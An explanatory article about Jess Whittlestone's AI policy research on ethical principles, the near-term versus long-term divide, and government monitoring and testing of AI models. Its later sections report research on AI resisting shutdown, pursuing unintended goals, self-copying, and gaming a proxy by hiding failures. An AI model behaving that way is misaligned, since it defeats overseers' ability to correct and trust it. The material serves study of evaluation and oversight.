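# Jess Whittlestone on frontier AI policy and the divide between near-term and long-term AI concerns

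## Who is Jess Whittlestone, and why did she argue that ethical principles are not enough?

Jess Whittlestone is a British researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) policy, the study of how governments, companies and the public should decide what AI systems to build, where to use them and who is responsible for the results. She worked at the University of Cambridge for four years and then moved to a think tank that advises the UK government. Her main papers, nearly all co-written, argue that lists of ethical principles settle little, that "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels for disagreements about AI, that governments need to measure AI for themselves, and that voluntary promises from developers are too weak a safeguard.

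Whittlestone studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford and then took a PhD in behavioural science at the University of Warwick. Her doctoral research examined what it means to call people rational, and whether psychologists had shown human reasoning to be as bad as many claimed. She told the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of her two Cambridge employers, that she thinks they had not (*Meet the Researcher*, 2021). During the doctorate she spent a year working part-time for the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy. She advised government departments on data science and machine learning, and was struck by how keen officials were to use tools they did not really understand.

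In 2018 she took a research post in AI policy at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. She later became deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that spans both Cambridge centres. In December 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a small UK think tank concerned with extreme risks, appointed her Head of AI Policy. She started in March 2022, developing CLTR's AI recommendations and urging senior policymakers to adopt them. She has continued that advocacy, arguing in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* (November 2025) that safety can stay on the agenda even when ministers have other priorities.

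Biographies give different titles for her current post. GovAI, a research organisation she is affiliated with, lists her on its 2026 *Team* page as a Senior Adviser on AI Policy at CLTR, and Hamish Hobbs as CLTR's Director of AI Policy. Two undated pages, CLTR's *Dr Jess Whittlestone* and GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*, call her Head of AI Policy. The adviser title is probably current, because Hobbs is now the director.

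Whittlestone told TIME in 2023 that she had always been interested in how societies make decisions. In 2017 she wrote a profile of "improving institutional decision-making" for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. Its opening, which survives in 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile*, discusses the US decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near certainty, though the phrase could easily mean a 70 or 80 per cent chance. Whittlestone proposed improving decision-making itself, through better forecasts, better ways of judging expertise and better incentives, because this would help with almost every other problem.

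Moss, Clayton and Green, who later organised a group around the idea, pointed out that she had never said which institutions counted as "key". 80,000 Hours has since rewritten the profile as *Improving decision making in key institutions*, keeping much of her text and stressing how unsure its staff are about what would work. But the Iraq example is a good introduction to her first well-developed argument about AI, because by 2018 companies and committees were agreeing on phrases about AI that each could interpret in its own way.

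### What a list of principles leaves undecided

In AI ethics, a principle is a high-level statement of a value that AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy or autonomy. Organisations published many of them in 2017 and 2018. Several thousand researchers and others signed the Asilomar AI principles, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the engineering body IEEE, the Partnership on AI, Google and a House of Lords committee produced similar lists. Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi suggested in 2018 that many of these principles could be reduced to five: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), justice and explicability, which means that people can understand an AI system and hold someone to account for it.

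In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone and her Cambridge colleagues Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen Cave doubted how much this agreement was worth. They could not tell whether many groups had reached the same view independently or had read the same papers. They did think a short list of principles was useful because it gives people from different fields something to agree on, can raise the standing of shared values inside an institution, and can develop into professional codes or laws. But they objected that such a list does not settle what to do in a particular case.

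Whittlestone and colleagues drew their evidence from medicine, where four of those five principles come from. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress based their textbook of medical ethics on autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, and bioethicists have had decades to learn how useful these principles are. Some philosophers would give principles no weight and judge each case on its particulars. Others want to use principles alongside "paradigm" cases, which a doctor can compare with a new one. Even Beauchamp and Childress accept that principles can't guide anyone without an account of how each applies in a specific situation and how to balance them when they conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues thought AI ethics had principles but still lacked such an account.

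If anything, the comparison with medicine makes AI look better than it should. Doctors are licensed and owe duties to their patients. A software company has customers and shareholders, but its product may affect people who are neither.

One lesson from medicine is that people interpret the same principle differently. Bioethicists who objected to the four principles complained that "justice" does not specify what is just, so doctors have to decide for themselves. Similarly, nearly everyone wants AI to be fair, but people disagree on deep political grounds about what fairness is. They may also rank values differently. More individualist cultures, for instance, may put more weight on personal privacy than more collectivist ones.

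Principles are also extremely general, which makes them easy to sign. Hardly anyone opposes AI for "the benefit of humanity", since the phrase commits nobody to anything. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast it with pledges by technology companies not to develop autonomous weapons. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept such a pledge, but it concerns a single sector and many people reject it. Making principles more precise seems to reduce agreement on them, so tightening up the existing lists may not be enough.

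The most serious problem with principles is that they conflict in practice. Whittlestone and her co-authors take an example from the House of Lords committee on AI, which declared in 2018 that it was unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Suppose a hospital has a program that diagnoses an illness more accurately than its doctors can, but nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers. Under the committee's rule, the hospital cannot use the program, and patients may die whom it would have saved. The committee had in effect put explicability ahead of beneficence, without presenting this as a choice.

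### Naming the tension

Whittlestone and colleagues call such a conflict a tension. People seem able to have one thing they value only by sacrificing another, but the conflict may be "apparent, contingent or fundamental". In a strict trade-off, nobody can have more of one value without less of the other, so somebody has to choose. Many tensions in AI, however, are contingent, which means they come from the limits of present technology or institutions, and better methods or rules might remove them.

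In the hospital example, someone first has to decide what counts as a full and satisfactory explanation. If it means a complete account of the program's reasoning, few complex models will ever pass. If it means enough for a doctor to check the result and a patient to challenge it, some models may already pass, in which case there is no real conflict. Then there are factual questions, such as how many more patients the program diagnoses correctly and whether it does as well for every kind of patient.

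The next question is whether the conflict will last. Machine-learning researchers were already trying to build models that are both accurate and interpretable, and Whittlestone and her co-authors credit open acknowledgement of the trade-off with motivating that work. If a usable model of this kind is two years away, the hospital only has to decide what to do until then, which is a much smaller decision than choosing permanently between saving lives and understanding how the machine does it.

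The hospital still has no way to decide how many lives an explanation is worth. Whittlestone and her co-authors suggest that sometimes the benefit will be so large, and the accuracy so reliable, that all users agree to do without a full explanation. I would not rely heavily on that condition outside medicine. Unlike a patient offered a diagnosis, a prisoner cannot refuse a computed estimate of the risk of reoffending, and most of the benefit of an accurate estimate goes to other people. Even in the medical study they cite, by Song and colleagues (2018), the forecasts were of how patients with chronic disorders of consciousness would fare, and relatives who have to act on such a forecast have good reason to want it explained.

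The authors single out four tensions as central to present uses of AI, and expect others to turn up.

| What people want from AI | What it may cost | How the conflict arises |
|---|---|---|
| Better and more efficient public services | Privacy and autonomy | Improving health care, education or social care takes large amounts of personal data |
| More accurate decisions and predictions | Fair and equal treatment | A program may be more accurate overall and still discriminate against groups for whom representative data is missing |
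| Personalised messages, offers and services | Solidarity and citizenship | Finely sorting people helps each to find what suits them, and may weaken what they have in common |
| Convenience and empowerment through automation | Self-actualisation and dignity | Automation frees time for rewarding activities, and may also cause skills and practices to wither |

These tensions are harder to sort into strict and removable conflicts than the definitions suggest. If a program makes more mistakes about a minority because its developers lack data on that group, collecting more data might remove the conflict between accuracy and fairness, but it would also intrude further on the members' privacy, creating another tension. Even perfect data would not settle which notion of fairness to apply.

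Where a trade-off is strict, Whittlestone and colleagues leave the choice to "a complex political process". Weighing costs and benefits can be an important part of that process, but they argue it is not enough, because values are vague and hard to quantify, and quantifying them often hides value judgements. They also want extensive public engagement. Where better technology or governance could remove the conflict, a society can hold the technology back while researchers look for a remedy, use it now and accept the drawbacks, or combine the two. They note that this choice is itself a tension between short-term and long-term interests, since holding the technology back means that people who would have benefited today must wait.

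Describing an ethical problem as a tension between values can make a breach of the rules sound like a hard moral choice. Whittlestone and her co-authors describe Google DeepMind's work with London's Royal Free Hospital as a conflict between protecting patients' data and diagnosing acute kidney injury earlier. That description is accurate, but the UK's data protection regulator had found in 2017 that the hospital broke data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The promised benefits also need checking, because there is no trade-off if they are not real. Whittlestone herself told TIME that AI companies often justify further development by benefits they have not substantiated.

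### From one paper to a research programme

In 2019, Whittlestone and her Cambridge colleagues expanded the argument into a research roadmap with the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that had helped to fund the paper. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, the roadmap kept the four tensions and added two tasks for researchers. The first was to find out how different disciplines, sectors and cultures use words such as privacy, bias and explainability, and to build agreement on their meanings where possible. Where it was not possible, researchers should develop terms that at least keep people from misunderstanding each other. The second was to gather evidence of how these technologies affect different groups, particularly disadvantaged ones, and to ask those groups what they think.

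The call for evidence seems the more important addition, because a public debate about accuracy and fairness will make little progress if nobody has measured either. In his comments on the roadmap, Cave went further than the paper, warning that principles "risk distracting from developing measures with real bite, like regulation".

Later that year Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya examined a single conflict at length in *The Tension Between Openness and Prudence in AI Research*. AI researchers have a strong habit of publishing openly, but some had begun to worry about what others might do with their work. A few months earlier OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and researchers had argued over whether this was responsible. Whittlestone and Ovadya traced such arguments to differences in belief as well as value. Two researchers who care equally about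 open science may still disagree because only one expects criminals to use a published model, and evidence could bring them closer. More evidence will not help if they agree about the criminals but differ over how much openness matters.

Two other papers complicate the picture in a helpful way. Her Leverhulme CFI biography lists *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. They argued that misunderstanding does more to undermine trust between East Asia and the West than people tend to suppose, relative to real disagreement about values, and that people can sometimes agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the abstract value behind it. So agreement on principles is neither sufficient for cooperation nor always necessary. Then in 2021 Cave, Whittlestone and others published *Using AI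 Ethically to Tackle Covid-19* in the *BMJ*, where they used the four principles of medical ethics to show how AI could go wrong in a pandemic. The 2019 paper had left room for this, since its authors thought principles useful as a checklist. (In between, she and Carina Prunkl had made a related complaint about the labels "near-term" and "long-term".)

### Do principles work in some other way?

Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) was the most direct reply. Seger grants that principles are hard to turn into explicit rules and design guidelines, and that developers who adopt them have been accused of "ethics washing", or using ethics for show. These complaints apply to principles as a starting point for rules, but she suggests that their main value lies in their cultural influence.

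This is less of a contradiction than the title implies. Whittlestone and colleagues had themselves written that principles encourage commitment to shared values and can make those values more prominent in institutions' decisions. They treated this as a side benefit, whereas Seger makes it the main point. If she is right, critics have been judging principles by the wrong standard.

Whether the influence is real is an empirical question, and a 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues is discouraging. They gave ethical scenarios to software engineering students and professional developers, some of whom had seen a code of ethics. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to either group's answers on any scenario. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, cite this as a reason to doubt that principles guide decisions. It is weaker evidence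 against Seger's claim, because a culture forms over years, through hiring, training and what colleagues tolerate, and showing someone a document before a questionnaire hardly tests that. Testing her claim would require a study of organisations over time.

Taddeo and colleagues focus more on who should do the balancing and how, which the 2019 paper left open. They cite that paper for the point that neither principles nor technical tools can supply the correct balance. To apply the UK Ministry of Defence's AI principles, they propose an independent ethics board with members from the armed forces, technology suppliers, civil society and other affected groups. The board would divide an AI system's life into stages, work out what each principle requires at each stage, and set criteria for balancing principles that conflict in a given use. It should be independent because developers who interpret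 a principle for themselves may pick whichever reading suits them. Independence also stops an institution from leaving hard moral choices to employees who lack the expertise or resources to make them.

A board like this is much more definite than "a complex political process", and it can keep records that outsiders can examine. But strict trade-offs, in which somebody loses, are difficult to settle this way. Taddeo and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and want members to argue their way to norms whose effects every party could accept as fair. They think this is achievable if all legitimate interests are properly represented and the discussion follows suitable ground rules. In defence, though, the people with the most at stake may be civilians in another country, who would depend on civil society groups and bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross to speak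 for them.

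## Should concerns about AI be divided into near-term and long-term?

By the late 2010s, researchers who studied AI's effects on society had split into two loose camps. One worked on harms from existing systems, such as lost privacy and racial bias, while the other worried about AI far more capable than any that existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the second camp wide attention, which some in the first resented. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that such fears were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

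Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called people focused on near-term AI "presentists" and those focused on long-term AI "futurists". Many futurists reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them. Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality leads other people to oppose racial bias. Presentists prefer problems they can observe and test, and some feared that speculation would make their field less respectable. He thought it more useful to distinguish researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest from those who pursue it to benefit society. People in the second group could work together on professional norms, technical research that makes any AI system safer, and policy, whether they worried more about the near term or the long term.

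Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who have both written papers with Whittlestone, made a similar appeal in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). Policies and collaborations that begin now could shape what happens much later, so people worried about the long term have reason to care about the present. People worried about present problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term.

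Under both proposals, the two camps would cooperate but remain separate. Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" described the disagreement.

### Four dimensions in place of two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the definitions did not match. Their clearest example is a 2017 careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. The first definition depends on when an issue arises, while the second depends on how advanced AI is. Disinformation fits both, because it exists today and better AI could worsen it. A harm that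 today's systems will cause only after twenty years of use fits neither.

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that the labels run together:

- Capabilities: how advanced the AI systems in question are.
- Impacts: how far into the future the effects on society reach.
- Certainty: how well established the problem is, as opposed to speculative.
- Extremity: how large the harm could be.

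Each is a spectrum, so an issue can sit anywhere along it. Three cases show why it helps to keep them apart.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased algorithm in use today | Current | Immediate | High, since researchers can measure the bias | Serious for the people it misjudges |
| The same bias entrenching inequality for decades | Current | Long-lasting | Middling, since the lasting effect is a forecast | Potentially very large |
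| Loss of control over far more advanced AI | Far beyond current | Possibly permanent | Low | As large as harm can be |

Neither label fits the middle case on its own, because the technology is near-term but the consequences are long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers had neglected such questions as a result. They placed most of their own work in this category, while the AI Now Institute in New York seemed to them to focus squarely on current systems and immediate effects.

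Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the dimensions are related. Anyone who wants to study the largest possible harms will probably have to accept some speculation. They think this tension between extremity and certainty may be the main source of the divide between the camps. Their "certainty" could be divided further, though, because it mixes how likely a harm is with how well people understand it, and a danger can be both well understood and improbable.

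The labels can also obscure what people disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem today. That seems right, but the survey was still relevant to Etzioni's position. By Baum's account, he thought that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. On that view, a late arrival date is a good reason to work on something else, though not a reason to think the danger is unreal.

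Such priorities depend on both normative and empirical beliefs. Normative beliefs concern what matters, for instance whether we owe more to people alive now than to people who will live later, or whether the worst off should come first. Empirical beliefs concern how fast AI will advance, how much damage a loss of privacy does over time, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for machines that do not exist. The AI researcher Andrew Ng doubted that such preparation is useful, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. These beliefs do not divide people into two groups. For example, someone who expects very powerful AI within five years may work on it purely for the sake of people alive today.

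Prunkl and Whittlestone end by asking researchers to say which sense of "near-term" or "long-term" they mean, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand why others have different ones. These requests are sensible and take little effort, but they depend on goodwill, and there is little sign that they calmed anyone. Four years later, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, still saw a "growing divide" between people focused on short-term and long-term implications. Their own ten priorities cover both, and include the slow psychological and cultural effects of AI already in daily use.

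### Lasting effects without superintelligence

Whittlestone had begun to work on the neglected area before the 2020 paper. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected to terms such as "human-level AI" because a system could change society enormously without resembling a human mind. They preferred "transformative AI", which others were already using loosely, and distinguished three levels of it. At every level the change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

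Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would alter the basic measures of human progress as sharply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Narrowly transformative AI may need no new technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance tools could irreversibly change the powers of the state.

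Reversibility is a useful addition because it makes people explain why an effect would last. It also complicates the case in the middle of the table. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias in AI out of their framework because they argue that humanity has made much progress against such biases and so can reverse them to a significant degree. Yet Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked how injustices from current algorithms might have irreversible consequences for inequality. An organisation can withdraw a biased program fairly easily, so the inequality would last for decades only if something sustained it after the program was gone.

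The best candidate is the account of lasting inequality in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and talent, so they build better products and gain more of the market. Groups already disadvantaged by facial recognition and hiring software are also less able to afford benefits such as personalised medicine. This is a believable way for inequality to last, although biased software is only a small part of it.

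Whittlestone and Clarke trace five harms this way, from a present trend to what it could become: worse conflict, greater vulnerability to attack and accident, concentrated power, a weaker ability to solve problems together, and loss of control to AI. For example, researchers caused a traffic-sign model to misclassify a stop sign as a yield sign by making an imperceptible change to the image. If hospitals and transport networks come to depend on such models, similar attacks could put many lives at risk.

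Their account of losing control starts from an equally ordinary problem. AI systems may pursue what people can measure instead of what they value. A police force might deploy AI to make a community safer and later discover that the AI had only improved *reported* safety, by driving down complaints and hiding failures. If nobody notices until society depends on the system, correcting it may be very difficult or impossible. Whittlestone and Clarke think a gradual loss of control like this may be more plausible than the better-known story of a single AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent. If so, the second and third cases in the table are more similar than they appear.

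In a companion paper, *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) examine effects that many future generations would feel, and suggest a hundred years from now as a rough starting point. An impact qualifies if it makes a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely, locks in some important feature of the world, such as a totalitarian regime, or otherwise changes how good the world is from then on. They find possible impacts in science, cooperation and conflict, power, the way societies form beliefs, and the values that shape the future. For example, AI that helps a country find its rival's hidden nuclear launch sites could undermine the stability that depends on each side being able to strike back.

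By this standard, a few decades of entrenched inequality would not be long-term. So the meaning of "long-term" varies even within Whittlestone's own work, which supports her advice to define the term each time.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by other researchers, similarly proposes ways that existing kinds of AI could affect the risk of extinction from previously identified causes. All of these works describe possible effects, and some of the links they propose are better supported than others. Whittlestone and Clarke note that researchers dispute whether recommendation algorithms polarise people, and that only the social media companies have the data to find out. They also do not estimate how likely each harm is, so a government could not tell from the chapter which one to spend money on first.

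### Whittlestone's own balance

In her 2021 interview with CSER, Whittlestone said that scenarios in which humans lose control to AI of equal or greater intelligence were worth preparing for, but that they were "quite a narrow way" of thinking about the future. She saw a "sweet spot" in capabilities that were already attracting a lot of research and might become products within five to ten years, because people could foresee their effects and still have time to prepare. She also wanted many more kinds of people to help imagine the future of AI, since most work of this kind collects predictions from experts.

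By 2023, attention had shifted towards extreme risks. Whittlestone, who had mostly worked on these risks herself, told TIME she was "almost worrying" that the shift had gone too far. She said UK policy discussions were concentrating on safety and security and giving less attention to inequality, disinformation, damage to democracy and the concentration of power. She had encouraged UK officials to involve AI ethics experts in that autumn's AI summit. She said there are sometimes trade-offs between addressing present harms and extreme risks, but that many remedies help with both, such as "oversight and accountability and more scrutiny of tech companies".

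This is a large concession to the presentists. If security risks can push inequality down the agenda in London, then attention is limited, and using better terms will not increase it.

"Oversight", one of the shared remedies, is about as general as "fairness", and Whittlestone's 2019 paper on principles warned that people easily agree on general words. An inspector auditing a hiring program needs data on how it treats different groups of applicants, while one testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists and a secure place to work. A single regulator could do both, and the legal power to demand access to a company's systems would help with either. But the regulator would still have to decide how many people to hire for each.

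### Do extreme risks distract from present harms?

The four dimensions clear up misunderstandings but do not resolve the competition for resources. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, tried to address that competition directly. They wrote after hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and critics had replied that research funding and attention are limited. Sætra and Danaher recommend the methods that companies use to manage risk. An organisation scores each risk by likelihood and impact, responds in proportion, and makes sure its responses fit together. On their illustrative chart, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a lower impact. A government could then acknowledge the risk of runaway AI and decide to tolerate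 it for now.

They doubt that this will satisfy everyone. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those worried about present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and link the preoccupation with existential risk to an ideology with roots in eugenics. For critics like these, deciding which risks to count is itself an exercise of power. Prunkl and Whittlestone's framework does not accommodate this objection well. Its dimensions describe issues, and the beliefs behind them are those of sincere researchers, whereas these critics are asking who is speaking and whose interests that serves.

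Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, including Prunkl, later examined the charge of distraction in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They reconstruct it as the claim that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and companies steer discussion towards the future, and turns politicians' attention to AI that does not yet exist. They judge this claim largely unsupported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider that useless.

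These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the lead authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, though the arguments can be judged independently of his affiliation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It reports three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely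 each outcome was and how much it would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first study that rating rose by 0.18 points. However, in the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third study found no such drop. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

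That is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias and job losses, but it is much weaker evidence about governments. Survey participants can rate both kinds of risk as highly as they like, whereas governments have to divide limited money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. Whittlestone's remark to TIME was about these effects. It is only one insider's impression, but a survey of the public cannot refute it. Testing it would require following budgets, staff and legislation over several years.

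### Are there really two communities?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics may form separate groups even if their subjects overlap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

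They also call the links between the fields fragile, because 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields run through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. But the figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is typical of co-authorship networks.

The headline figure, that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay inside one field, also needs care. Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller class 27 per cent as purely safety, 22 per cent as purely ethics and 51 per cent as mixed. If half the authors belong to both fields, it is hard to see how so many collaborations could stay inside one, unless the measure leaves out those involving mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller's keywords may also exaggerate the mixing, since a single matching term can move an author into the mixed group. There does seem to be a gap between the fields, but its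 size depends heavily on how one sorts people.

The division between "safety" and "ethics" also differs slightly from the one between "long-term" and "near-term", since some safety researchers work on the security of systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the camps are more social and institutional than intellectual, which fits Prunkl and Whittlestone's suspicion that the camps differ less in subject matter than their labels suggest. It also means that clearer definitions alone will not get people who attend different conferences and apply to different funders to work together.

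Stix and Maas (2021) offer a more practical approach in *Bridging the Gap*. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they agree that the real disagreements do not divide neatly into near-term and long-term camps, but they do not try to resolve them. They borrow from constitutional law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible examples. An audit law could win votes from both people who fear discrimination and people who fear catastrophe. The two groups would probably disagree again once the auditors had to choose what to inspect first.

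## How can governments find out what AI systems can do and what harm they cause?

Before auditors can choose what to inspect first, they need to know where companies are using AI and what tends to go wrong. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, thought governments badly lacked this knowledge. They pointed to the rapid spread of facial recognition, deepfake videos, biased software, and recommendation systems that might radicalise people, all of which had recently caught governments unprepared. The underlying technologies had been in development for well over a decade, so officials could have monitored their progress.

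Governments routinely track inflation and road traffic, but for AI they mostly convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard. Much of the necessary data was already public, because AI researchers tend to publish openly and score their systems on shared tests, known as benchmarks. But no one in government had the job of collecting the results and interpreting them for policymakers.

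### From a single audit to continuous testing

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating that measurement over time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has since used these definitions.

Facial recognition shows why repeated testing matters. In 2018 the Gender Shades project, a one-off audit by outside researchers, found that systems sold by IBM, Microsoft and others worked less well for some people than for others, depending on gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. The following year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems, found significant differences between demographic groups, and published some 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to go further and test such products continuously. Companies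 update their software all the time, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

They proposed monitoring two broad areas. One was systems already in use, which governments could test for bias, robustness (whether a system still works when conditions change) and possible misuse. Where no good test existed, a government could pay for one, for instance by collecting recordings of regional accents to check whether speech recognition works for everyone.

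The other area was research, where officials could count papers to see which subjects were attracting attention, follow benchmark scores, and track the data and computing power that went into new systems. Comparing two scores can be more informative than following one. For example, ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has harder variants made of confusing photographs, cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the original test but not on the variants, systems are getting more capable without getting more reliable.

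Regulators could use the results to check whether products obey the law, and buyers could consult rankings of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems. Ministers could compare their country's research with that of others and direct funding to neglected subjects. A sudden rise in work on AI for cyberattacks might prompt them to spend more on defence. Governments would also have a say in what counts as a fair or safe system, which Whittlestone and Clark feared companies would otherwise decide for themselves.

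That fear is one reason they wanted the core of the work done inside government. Officials who set the questions are more likely to get answers they can use, and a ministry that employs people who understand AI can also consult them on other issues. Universities and companies could do some of the technical work, as long as the government set the objectives and kept the main datasets and tools.

Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting with small pilot projects, each answering a question that particular officials already had. One would examine which people AI datasets represent and pay to fill the gaps. Others would hold competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, track which jobs AI is taking on, keep a national record of harm caused by AI, or work out who controls the talent, data and computing power behind AI.

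All this requires little from companies. Whittlestone and Clark explained in a footnote that governments would study what was on the market and would not seek more information than "a standard customer could expect to get". They noted a possible exception for security work, where companies might share confidential information about emerging threats. Customer access is enough to test a facial recognition product for bias, but not to examine a model that a company has not released or that only its own staff can run.

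### Testing models before the public gets them

Two years later, Whittlestone and Clark co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) with 19 others. The paper starts with evaluation inside the company developing the model. It covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political and social disruption. General-purpose models can acquire abilities that their developers neither intended nor predicted, so somebody has to look for them.

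"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model is able to do things that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to build a weapon, manipulating people, or copying itself to other machines and earning money to keep running. Alignment evaluations test whether the model would behave in harmful ways, for example by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting shutdown.

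The second question is much harder. A model's answer that it does not object to being switched off is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent this. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want alignment tests across as many situations as possible, including traps designed to elicit bad behaviour, along with research into the model's internal workings. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm were it misused or misaligned. The developer would then need very strong evidence of good behaviour, and strong controls against misuse, before releasing it.

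Before training a model, developers would examine smaller or earlier ones to try to forecast what it will be able to do. They would then test it at intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, they would delay or pause training, change their methods or settle for a weaker model. Before release, outside researchers and auditors would run their own tests. The developer would then widen access gradually as evidence of safety built up, and would keep testing after release because users find applications that nobody anticipated. Even a model used only inside the company might need testing before it is used.

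This is far more access than Whittlestone and Clark sought in 2021, but the tests cover fewer harms. Shevlane and colleagues leave out risks that depend heavily on how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. That excludes much of what Whittlestone and Clarke had written about, including entrenched inequality and the concentration of power. A government that relied only on these tests would know a good deal about whether a model could help a terrorist, but it would still need the statistics Whittlestone and Clark had proposed, on who is using AI and who controls its inputs, because the tests would show almost nothing about whether the model was making a few companies too powerful.

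### How far can anyone trust the results?

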